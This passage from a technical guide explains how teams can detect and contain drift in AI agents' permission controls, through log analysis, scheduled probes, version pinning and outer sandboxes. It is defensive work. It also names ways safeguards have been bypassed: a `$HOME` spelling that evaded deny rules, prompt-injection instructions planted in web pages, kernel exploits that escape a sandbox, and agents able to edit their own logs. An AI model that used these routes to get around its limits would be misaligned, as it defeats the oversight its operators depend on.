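Next, P-DIFF looks for a yes-or-no question that divides the log into two groups with fewer changes in total. "Is the file in `secrets`?" gives 0, 0, 1, 1 for the files in that folder and 1, 1, 1 for the others. The total falls from three changes to one, so P-DIFF keeps the question. It then tries dividing the `secrets` group by file, which gives 0, 1 for each file. This would raise the total to two changes, so P-DIFF stops.

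The result is a decision tree (a set of questions that lead to a rule) with a history attached to each rule. In this example, the client always allowed reads in `src`, but it denied reads in `secrets` through Tuesday and allowed them from Wednesday. An ordinary decision tree ignores the order of events, so it would record only that half of the reads in `secrets` succeeded.

In daily use, P-DIFF learns the tree from past entries and checks each new entry against it. If it had learned from Monday's and Tuesday's entries, it would report a change as soon as the client allowed the read on Wednesday. An administrator would then either confirm the change or correct the settings. To limit alerts, P-DIFF by default reports only requests that used to fail and now succeed.

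The tree also helps after an incident. If someone asks why the agent could read `secrets/b.txt` on Thursday, P-DIFF traces that rule back to the change between Tuesday and Wednesday, so the team knows which edits and vendor notices to examine.

An agent client has more possible outcomes than P-DIFF's two, because it can also ask a person or a classifier. If the log recorded every approved call as "allowed", a call that a developer had approved would look the same as one that ran without a prompt. A team could instead record 1 when a call ran without a person's approval and 0 otherwise. If the client stopped asking for approval, the recorded value would then change from 0 to 1.

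### P-DIFF's results

Xiang and colleagues tested P-DIFF on logs from five systems. They trained it on the first 70% of each period and used it to look for changes in the remaining 30%. For the forensic test, they gave it requests that a change had made possible and checked whether it found that change.

| System | Requests and period | Changes found | False alarms | Causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
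| Wikipedia | 369 million in two weeks | 25 of 25 | 0 | 61 of 63 |
| A research centre's website | 5.9 million in 11 months | 16 of 18 | 5 | 53 of 60 |
| A course website | 3.8 million in 11 months | 17 of 18 | 3 | 59 of 60 |
| A company's firewall | 100,000 in three hours | 18 of 21 | 4 | 51 of 60 |
| A research group's website | 32,000 in one month | 17 of 17 | 0 | 59 of 60 |

P-DIFF found 93 of the 99 changes, with rates between 86% and 100% on individual systems. Its average precision, the share of reported changes that were real, was 89%. In the forensic test, it found the right cause for 283 of 303 requests, or 93%.

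Only the Wikipedia test used real changes to access rules. The other four organisations had kept no history of their rule changes, so Xiang and colleagues took real requests, invented the rule changes and calculated what the results would have been. The perfect score on Wikipedia is therefore the best evidence that the method works in practice, though it rests on 25 changes in one system. Administrators there would have had 25 alerts to check in about four days, which is a modest workload.

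Most errors came from objects that appeared rarely or not at all in the first part of the log. In one false alarm, the log showed the server denying access to two files in a folder, and P-DIFF inferred that the whole folder was closed. When the server allowed access to a third file, P-DIFF reported a change, although that file had always been open. Accuracy on the research centre's website also fell in a month when its administrator moved it to another server and added many pages, but recovered after P-DIFF had learned from the new entries. A team that connects a large new MCP server should expect a similar burst of alerts.

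The smallest of the five logs had 32,000 requests. At 300 tool calls a session, a team would need about 107 sessions to collect as many, and it could combine only sessions that ran under the same rules. P-DIFF might also treat related shell commands as unrelated. It can group files by folder, but `git push` and `git -C . push` have no such common structure.

### What each method misses

Comparing settings can reveal a dangerous permission before the agent uses it, but it can't detect a change in how the vendor's code applies the settings. During the Copilot fault, an administrator who hashed the data loss prevention policy every hour would have got the same value every time.

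A log records what the software did, so it can reveal such a fault, but only for actions the agent has tried. P-DIFF marks a request as unknown if it involves something new, and asks an administrator to check it. The alert for `update_ticket` would therefore arrive after the agent had first called the tool and perhaps closed a customer's ticket.

Many agents also keep poor logs. Dutta and Moharir scored each of their 13 agents from 0 to 100 on how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident involving it. Coding agents averaged 34.6, and agents that mainly search documents averaged 21.0. P-DIFF also assumes that nobody has altered the log. An agent that runs with the user's privileges can usually edit files in the user's account, so the log should go to another machine.

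Together, the two methods help to locate the cause of a change:

| | Log shows no change | Log shows a change |
|---|---|---|
| Same hash | no drift detected | look at the vendor's code, its server-side switches and the environment |
| Different hash | the edit may have opened something the agent hasn't used yet | start with the edited setting |

The top left cell is the least reassuring one, because a broken rule that the agent has never tested also belongs there.

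### Scheduled probes

Scheduled probes detect changes that arrive without a new version by deliberately attempting forbidden actions. A team can use the same pairs of probes that it runs after an update. The probes should run against the live service from the type of account an ordinary employee has, since a vendor may change a switch for only some customers.

The interval between runs limits how long a fault can go undetected. Let T be the time between the starts of consecutive runs and d the time a run takes. If a lasting fault begins just after its probe has run, the next run finds it at most T + d later. If faults begin at random times, the average delay is about T/2 + d.

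A temporary fault can begin and end between two runs. If it lasts for a time L shorter than T, the chance that a probe coincides with it is L/T. The mistaken AWS permission described earlier was in place for 8 hours and 35 minutes. Customers couldn't probe Amazon's support systems, but they could have compared the published policy with a saved copy at regular intervals:

| Interval | Longest delay for a lasting fault | Chance of catching a change that lasts 8 h 35 min |
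|---|---|---|
| one week | 7 days | 5% |
| one day | 24 hours | 36% |
| six hours | 6 hours | 100% |
| one hour | 1 hour | 100% |

These limits apply only if the check covers the fault and the fault appears every time. If a fault affects one session in five at random, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it. It takes 14 runs, or two weeks of daily checks or 14 hours of hourly ones, to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). If the vendor has enabled the faulty code for one account in five, repeating the test on an unaffected account will never reveal it.

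Changes to auto mode's classifier take longer to detect. In the previous section's example, a team needs 536 attacks from before a server-side change and 536 from after it. At 50 different attacks a day, collecting the second set would take about 11 days.

Comparing hashes takes so little time that a team can do it at the start of every session, while probes of fixed rules take minutes and could run every few hours. An unexpected hash, or a notice from an MCP server that its tool list has changed, can also trigger an extra run. Somebody still has to read the alerts, so a probe failure at midnight on Friday may go unnoticed until Monday even if the probe runs every hour.

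### Using language models to find drift

Checks can give wrong results. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that tests whether a server is reachable at a stored address. If that address now belongs to another machine, the tool still reports success, and a language model relying on the tool would conclude that the original server is working.

RIVA uses two language-model agents to check cloud systems against their specifications. One chooses a property to check and interprets the results, while the other writes and runs the commands. The first agent may reach a conclusion only after the second has checked the same property with different tools, normally two. If the results conflict, the first agent can request further checks. The idea is that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way.

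Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a set of tasks from Microsoft Research in which an agent has to detect, locate or explain faults in cloud software. They ran each task five times with gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. To simulate a broken tool, they made the tool for reading logs or the one for reading performance data return an empty reply. They compared RIVA with ReAct, a common design in which one agent alternates between reasoning and using tools:

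| System | All tools correct | Broken log tool | Broken performance tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With one tool broken, RIVA solved 50.0% of the tasks on average, against 27.3% for ReAct. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's gain with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. But RIVA with K = 1, which requires no second check, also has two agents and did no better than ReAct, so the second check probably matters more. RIVA also scored higher with one tool broken than with all tools working. A broken tool is unlikely to help that much, which suggests that differences of a few points in this table are partly chance.

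With K = 3, RIVA solved no tasks because AIOpsLab didn't offer three different ways to check most properties. The agents kept looking for a third until they reached the step limit. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that a future version could instead give an answer with lower confidence. In a security check, a run that ends without an answer should count as a failure to verify the control.

These tasks concern faults in cloud software, not the permissions of AI agents. A system that solves half of them also isn't reliable enough to decide whether a control works. An exact comparison of two settings files doesn't need a model and will be right every time. A model may be more useful for explaining a difference or suggesting new probes, as long as a script runs the probes and a person can check the result.

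The second check is worth adopting even without a model. If a probe reports that the sandbox blocked a connection to a forbidden host, the script can look in that host's log. An entry for that connection would show that the request arrived and the probe's report was wrong.

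## Choosing when to update and where to enforce the limits

A team that finds a weakened control before installing an update can stay on the old version if the vendor allows it. To protect against changes it misses or can't postpone, the team also needs to enforce its most important limits outside the agent client.

### Controlling the client's version

Claude Code updates itself in the background if the customer used Anthropic's own installer. According to Anthropic, copies installed through Homebrew, WinGet or a Linux package manager normally don't change until someone updates them. Crosley's *Install and Update Claude Code CLI* describes two variables that stop updates. `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` stops only background updates, while `DISABLE_UPDATES` also blocks the manual `claude update` command.

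Customers can also delay updates. By default, the client follows the `latest` channel and receives each release as soon as it comes out. According to Anthropic, the `stable` channel provides a version that is usually about a week old and skips releases with major regressions, and administrators can require it through managed settings. Security fixes presumably also arrive about a week late on that channel.

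Version 2.1.163 added two stricter managed settings, `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion`. According to Anthropic, a client whose version is outside the permitted range exits at startup and displays a message asking the user to update through the organisation's own method. The commands for updating, installing and diagnosing the client still work, so the user can fix the problem.

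An organisation can give different groups different managed settings, which makes a staged rollout possible. Suppose 200 developers use version 2.1.282 and the team wants to move to 2.1.283:

1. For everyone, set both limits to 2.1.282 and turn off background updates. Otherwise a client might update itself past the maximum and then refuse to start.
2. Once the probes pass on 2.1.283, raise the maximum for a pilot group of 20, who install the new version.
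3. After a week without problems, raise the maximum for everyone else.
4. When all the developers have installed 2.1.283, raise the minimum.

Raising the minimum too early would lock out everyone who had not yet updated and would block a rollback. If the pilot group finds a fault, its members can reinstall 2.1.282 by passing that number to the installer, and the administrator can lower their maximum again. But a rollback brings back every fault the newer version fixed, and the older client may not support settings written for the newer one.

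A pilot mostly reveals common problems. If a fault affects one machine in fifty, a group of 20 has a 33% chance of including an affected machine (1 − 0.98²⁰), and reaching a 95% chance would take 149 machines. Pilot users can also easily overlook a missing prompt, so the probes are still needed to find loosened rules.

According to Anthropic, the version limits don't end a session that is already running, so one left open for weeks stays on the old version. If an administrator enters an invalid value, Claude Code ignores the limit. Anthropic calls this failing open "by design", presumably because a typo could otherwise lock out a whole company. Clients older than 2.1.163 probably ignore both limits, since Anthropic had not yet added them.

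An administrator can also disable the range by accident. By default, Claude Code takes most managed settings from only the highest-ranked source it finds. If the range is in a file on each machine and the organisation later delivers another policy from Anthropic's servers, Claude Code normally skips the file. The `/status` command shows which source Claude Code selected and, since version 2.1.242, which ones it skipped.

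OpenClaw has a looser equivalent. Its macOS app normally updates itself and then updates the local Gateway, the service behind the agent, to the matching version. An operator can pin the Gateway to the "extended-stable" channel, and OpenClaw says the app's updater never overrides that choice. The pin determines which releases the updater follows, whereas Claude Code's range can stop a client from starting. OpenClaw's app also never downgrades a newer Gateway, so operators have to roll back another way.

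### Changes that customers can't postpone

A version range applies only to the program on the customer's machine. Anthropic can still change its server-side switches and the server's part in auto mode. Cloud sessions run on machines Anthropic operates and don't read a managed file on the developer's laptop, so an administrator can manage most of them only through settings delivered from Anthropic's servers.

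Microsoft likewise runs the service behind Copilot. Its customers can turn some features off, but they can't keep an older version of the service. A company that uses an MCP server run by someone else has the same problem, although it can freeze the version of a server it runs itself.

Holding back the client can also leave an old client connected to a new server, a combination the vendor may have tested less thoroughly than the current client with that server. A team that stays on an old version for long should therefore keep running its scheduled probes, even though nothing on its own machines has changed.

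### Testing an update or installing its fixes

Testing an update before installing it delays its security fixes. Two 2026 incidents involving LiteLLM, a proxy that companies use to route requests to language models, support opposite policies. In one, wal.sh's *Maintaining Agent Sandbox Systems* reports, attackers began to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM about 36 hours after its disclosure and searched the tables that held customers' keys. A company that spent two days testing the repaired version would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

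In the other incident, attackers with stolen maintainer credentials published two LiteLLM releases that contained code for stealing credentials. The releases were available for about three hours, so a company that waited one day before installing each new release would have avoided them.

Claude Code 2.1.163, which Anthropic released late on Thursday 4 June 2026, is an example of an update that combined repairs with other changes. It fixed the fault that left some sessions without their organisation's rules. It also closed a gap that let the agent get around a deny rule for a home folder by writing `$HOME` instead of `~/`, as Ishikawa describes.

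According to Anthropic's *v2.1.163*, the same release let hooks that run when the agent stops give the agent feedback and keep it working. It also gave a backslash before a dollar sign a new meaning in skills, so some existing skills could behave differently after the update.

Suppose a company starts 100 unattended sessions a day and the missing rules affect 5% of them. Both numbers are invented for the example.

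| | Install at once | Test on Friday and Monday | Wait thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Thursday 4 June | Monday 8 June | Saturday 4 July |
| Sessions without the organisation's rules after the repair came out | 0 | about 20 | about 150 |
| Other changes in the release | reach everyone untested | tested first | tested first, and other customers have had time to report faults |

Two days of tests take four calendar days here because of the weekend. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely the release is to contain a serious fault of its own. Let q be the share of sessions that the old fault affects, and D the delay in days. Let p be the chance that the release contains a new fault that the delay would reveal, s the share of sessions the new fault would affect, and R the number of days the company would take to notice it and roll back. If the two faults do equal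 harm per session, waiting is better when

p × s × R > q × D

Suppose q = 0.05, a new fault affects every session (s = 1), and it takes five days to notice (R = 5). The four-day delay is then worthwhile if p is above 4%, and the thirty-day delay if p is above 30%. If the new fault affects one session in five (s = 0.2), the four-day delay is worthwhile only if p is above 20%, and the thirty-day delay is never worthwhile.

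The formula may underestimate the harm of waiting, because publishing a fix also reveals the fault to attackers. From 4 June, anyone who read the release notes could learn that `$HOME` got around some deny rules, and could use that in instructions hidden on a web page.

For fixed rules, most of the four-day delay is avoidable because the probes take minutes. A team that ran them on Friday morning could have installed the release by noon, after about three affected sessions. It could also have paused its unattended agents overnight. A team that required two full days of tests would have finished on Monday with a version that was no longer the newest, because 2.1.165 came out on Friday.

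A long delay makes more sense for releases that contain no relevant fixes, but it is a poor way to keep an old default. Version 2.1.228, which brought the auto mode default to most systems, also extended Read deny rules to the Write tool, according to Anthropic. A team that stayed on an older version to keep Manual mode missed that improvement. It could have pinned Manual mode and installed the update.

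Vendors can reduce the conflict by releasing urgent fixes separately. The first beta of macOS 27.3 stopped command-line tools from accepting compromised web certificates from the company eMudhra, according to MacRumors' *macOS 27.3 Includes an Important Security Fix* (2026). That version also changes how Macs handle app permissions, which customers would want to test. MacRumors expected Apple to include the certificate fix in a smaller update, 27.2.1, before the full release of 27.3. Customers could install such an update quickly and take longer to test the permission changes.

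### Which settings to pin

A setting is worth pinning, even to its current default, if changing it could remove the need for a person's approval, allow data to be sent somewhere new or switch off a control. In Codex, this would include the settings that block network access and let the agent write only to the current workspace. In OpenClaw, it would include the setting that prevents browsers from being enrolled automatically. Teams that use Claude Code should pin the starting mode, whichever one they prefer, because Anthropic has changed the default for some sessions more than once.

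Colours, display options and most performance settings can follow the vendor's default. If a team pins everything, its configuration file becomes so long that nobody reviews it, and the important lines are harder to find.

A customer who pins a setting also misses later improvements. A team that pinned Manual mode in 2025 still has it, although in Anthropic's experiment the auto mode classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. A team that permits only one exact model may keep using it after a newer one resists hidden instructions better. Each pin should therefore have a recorded reason, an owner and a review date. If nobody remembers why a setting was pinned, the team can test what happens without the pin.

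Some pins also permit more than they appear to. In Claude Code, an administrator can list the models that developers may select. An entry for `claude-opus-5` also permits later versions whose names extend it, such as Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Settings reference*. To permit only the named version, the administrator must also set `availableModelsMatch`. If the administrator sets a model in the managed settings, it is only the starting choice, and a developer can choose another for one session unless the list forbids it.

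A typo in the managed settings can leave one restriction in place but remove another. Since version 2.1.282, if Claude Code can't read the managed value of `disableAutoMode`, it treats auto mode as disabled. If it can't read the value of `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, it ignores the entry, so sessions can start without a sandbox. Running `claude doctor` on one machine after every edit lists the invalid entries.

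### What vendors say about their own rules

Vendors don't present permission rules as a complete defence. Cursor's *Agent Security* describes the run modes that control terminal commands as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Anthropic says the same about shell rules. It also promises only a "best-effort attempt" to apply Read deny rules to all of Claude Code's built-in tools that read files. Those rules don't cover a Python script that opens a file itself, and Anthropic recommends its sandbox for blocking that kind of access.

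NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an agent client can inspect a tool call before it runs but cannot monitor what a program started by that call does. NVIDIA's security testers therefore consider three limits mandatory: the agent can connect only to known hosts, it cannot write outside its workspace, and it can never change configuration files, even with the user's approval.

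In terms of updates, outer limits have a further advantage. Let I_v be the actions that version v of the client permits, and O the actions that the outer layers permit. The agent can do only what is in both sets, I_v ∩ O. An update may enlarge I_v without warning, but the result always stays within O. That guarantee holds only while O itself stays the same, and each outer layer has its own updates:

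| Layer | Client updates it survives | Updates that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | all, if it starts first and contains the whole client | the operating system and the sandbox program |
| Virtual machine | all, if the client runs inside it | the virtualisation software, the machine's image, its shared folders and its network settings |
| Network proxy | all, if the machine has no other route out | the proxy program and its list of permitted hosts |
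| Narrow credentials | all, if the agent can't obtain broader ones | the service that checks them |

#### Operating-system sandbox

A sandbox that the client sets up still depends partly on the client. Claude Code builds its sandbox from the customer's settings, so an update to the client can change which limits the operating system enforces. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in an organisation's sandbox settings could make the client drop nearly all of those settings. NVIDIA notes that many clients sandbox only shell commands and leave hooks and local MCP servers outside. Starting the whole client inside a separate sandbox avoids both problems.

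Operating system updates can also change whether a limit is enforced. wal.sh tested a macOS sandbox rule meant to limit a program to connections within the same machine, and on one kernel version the rule blocked outside connections. An unpublished report found that the same rule allowed them on a newer version. A single test on each version is weak evidence of a lasting fault, but it is reason enough to rerun the network probes after every macOS update.

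#### Virtual machine

Sandboxed programs usually share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. An agent that runs code exploiting a flaw in the kernel may escape the sandbox. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so NVIDIA prefers virtual machines for running agents and considers the extra computation modest compared with what the model uses. The protection still depends on what the administrator shares with the virtual machine. If the administrator shares a home folder, the agent can reach the files in it that the virtual machine was meant to protect.

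Moving an agent into a virtual machine can also remove the agent's own permission rules. Cowork, in Anthropic's desktop app, has an option to run each session in a full virtual machine. That machine doesn't contain the device's management policy or managed settings file, and Cowork doesn't fetch the organisation's Claude Code settings from Anthropic's console either. An administrator who turns on this stronger isolation should check which permission rules still apply.

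#### Network proxy

A proxy can refuse connections to unlisted hosts however the agent makes the request, but it may not stop a new function from sending data to a host already on the list. For example, if the list includes GitHub, a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't distinguish a download from a push.

The LiteLLM incidents show that a proxy is also a target, since it may hold the keys to every service behind it. According to wal.sh, LiteLLM's content checks also let requests through by default if the check's provider returned an error. A team that relies on a proxy has to patch and test it as carefully as it does the agent client.

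A network filter can also become unavailable for commercial reasons. Coder, a platform for running development environments, includes a filter called Agent Firewall. Since version 2.30.0 the filter has been part of the main program, so customers update both together. From version 2.32, customers need a paid add-on to use the filter, according to Coder's *Version Requirements*. An administrator who updates Coder for an unrelated fix should therefore check that the filter still works and that agents can't start without it.

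#### Narrow credentials

Credentials give the strongest protection against client updates, because a server run by another company or department checks them. If the agent's account on the `tickets` server can only read records, the server rejects any attempt to change a ticket, even if an update adds `update_ticket` and an overly broad wildcard allows it. A read-only credential for the code repository also blocks every form of `git push`, including those that a shell rule misses.

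NVIDIA recommends having a separate program, called a credential broker, give the agent short-lived credentials for one task instead of leaving permanent ones in the environment. The agent can then misuse a credential only until it expires. The service that accepts the credential can still change what a permission allows, as AWS did by mistake with its support role. Short-lived credentials also don't protect local files, which an agent can delete without contacting a server.

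Outer layers are often too coarse to replace the client's rules, and none of the four can prompt a developer to decide whether a particular push is a good idea. It makes sense to use them to block actions that must never happen and leave the client's prompts for actions that need judgement. A small team doesn't need all four layers. If it can make only one change, a read-only credential for the most valuable system is probably the easiest.

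### How macOS 27 changes app permissions

Apple's latest changes show how an operating system can redefine an outer limit. Many desktop agents ask for Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets an app reach files, messages and other protected data across the computer. On 2 October 2026, Apple warned that some developers used this permission in ways users did not fully understand (IBTimes UK, *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*). Apple argued that the risk would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous (Engadget, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*).

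The details came with the second beta of macOS 27.3 in mid-November. In version 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access lets an app read and send email, record the screen and control other apps. According to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, version 27.3 replaces it with Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for apps that automate other apps. With the override setting, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages, and can require the app to ask each time.

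Full Disk Access remains a separate permission. Its approval screen now explains the risks in more detail and encourages users to share specific folders instead. But the changes apply only to new requests, and existing permissions remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026).

Two Macs with the same version of macOS and the same agent can have different limits, so checking the macOS version isn't enough. An agent that received Full Disk Access under macOS 27.2 keeps it after the update, while a new user of the same agent sees the warning and may share only one folder. An organisation that wants the narrower access everywhere has to remove the old permissions and have its users grant new ones.

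macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 1 December 2026, when Apple released the third public beta, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). Appleosophy expected the final version in December, according to its article *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026). The rules may still change. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that Apple removed some switches in the third beta that had let testers turn off parts of the new privacy functions.

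Organisations used to give apps Accessibility access through a management profile, a file of settings installed on each Mac. Apple marked that ability as outdated in macOS 26.2 and removed it in 27.0. An Apple engineer confirms this in the developer forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta* and names a replacement that uses Apple's newer management system. If an organisation kept its old profile, newly installed apps would no longer have received the access automatically.

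macOS 27 also stopped asking users whether an app may open data that belongs to another developer's app. It now refuses by default, and users can change this in the privacy settings. The app still receives a normal-looking path, so the refusal can look like a missing file, as Crosley, in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, explains. An agent that meets this error may report that the file doesn't exist.

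Apple added at least one protection without documenting it. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a user who noticed that the terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder. This helps anyone who runs an agent in the terminal, because browser profiles hold passwords and cookies. But Apple could also remove the protection without notice, so a team that wants to rely on it should add a probe to check for it.

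### What customers can ask of vendors

Customers can ask for advance notice that gives an exact date and goes to the person responsible for the setting. Apple did better than most in one respect, by publishing a general warning 45 days before the second beta and then letting developers and administrators try the new permissions in that beta before release. The October warning alone was too vague to act on because it gave no date and didn't describe the new controls.

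They can also ask for a list of changed defaults that a program can read. An entry for the first stage of the auto mode change might look like this:

```json
{ "setting": "permissions.defaultMode",
  "minimum_version": "2.1.228",
  "old_default": "default",
  "new_default": "auto",
  "plans": ["Pro", "Max", "Ultra", "Team"],
  "effective": "2026-08-14",
  "keep_old_value": "set defaultMode to default" }
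```

A script could compare each entry with the customer's settings and report only the defaults the customer had not pinned. This would also help with server-side changes, because each entry has a date as well as a version. Changes in enforcement are harder to describe this way, so the vendor could publish example calls with their old and new outcomes, which customers could turn into probes.

Vendors have good reasons to update quickly. Describing a security hole weeks before closing it would help attackers. A safer default helps most when it reaches people who never open the settings, and those people would not respond to a notice. Keeping old behaviour for existing customers also adds testing work, since ten defaults that each have an old and a new form can be combined in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways.

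These reasons support making changes immediately when they close a security hole. They are less convincing for changes that remove a prompt or send data to another company, because delaying those by a month rarely exposes customers to a new danger. If Anthropic is concerned that delaying auto mode would leave people with a weaker form of review, it could offer the mode to everyone at once and change the default after a fixed notice period.

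The third request, that vendors preserve customers' choices, needs a similar distinction. If a customer has chosen a stricter value than the default, an update should keep it or ask before replacing it. A choice that grants broad access is different, because the person who made it may not have understood the risk. Apple's decision to leave Full Disk Access in place avoids breaking backup programs and other tools, but it also preserves the permissions that prompted Apple's warning. After the update, Apple could instead show each user the apps that have this access and ask which should keep it.
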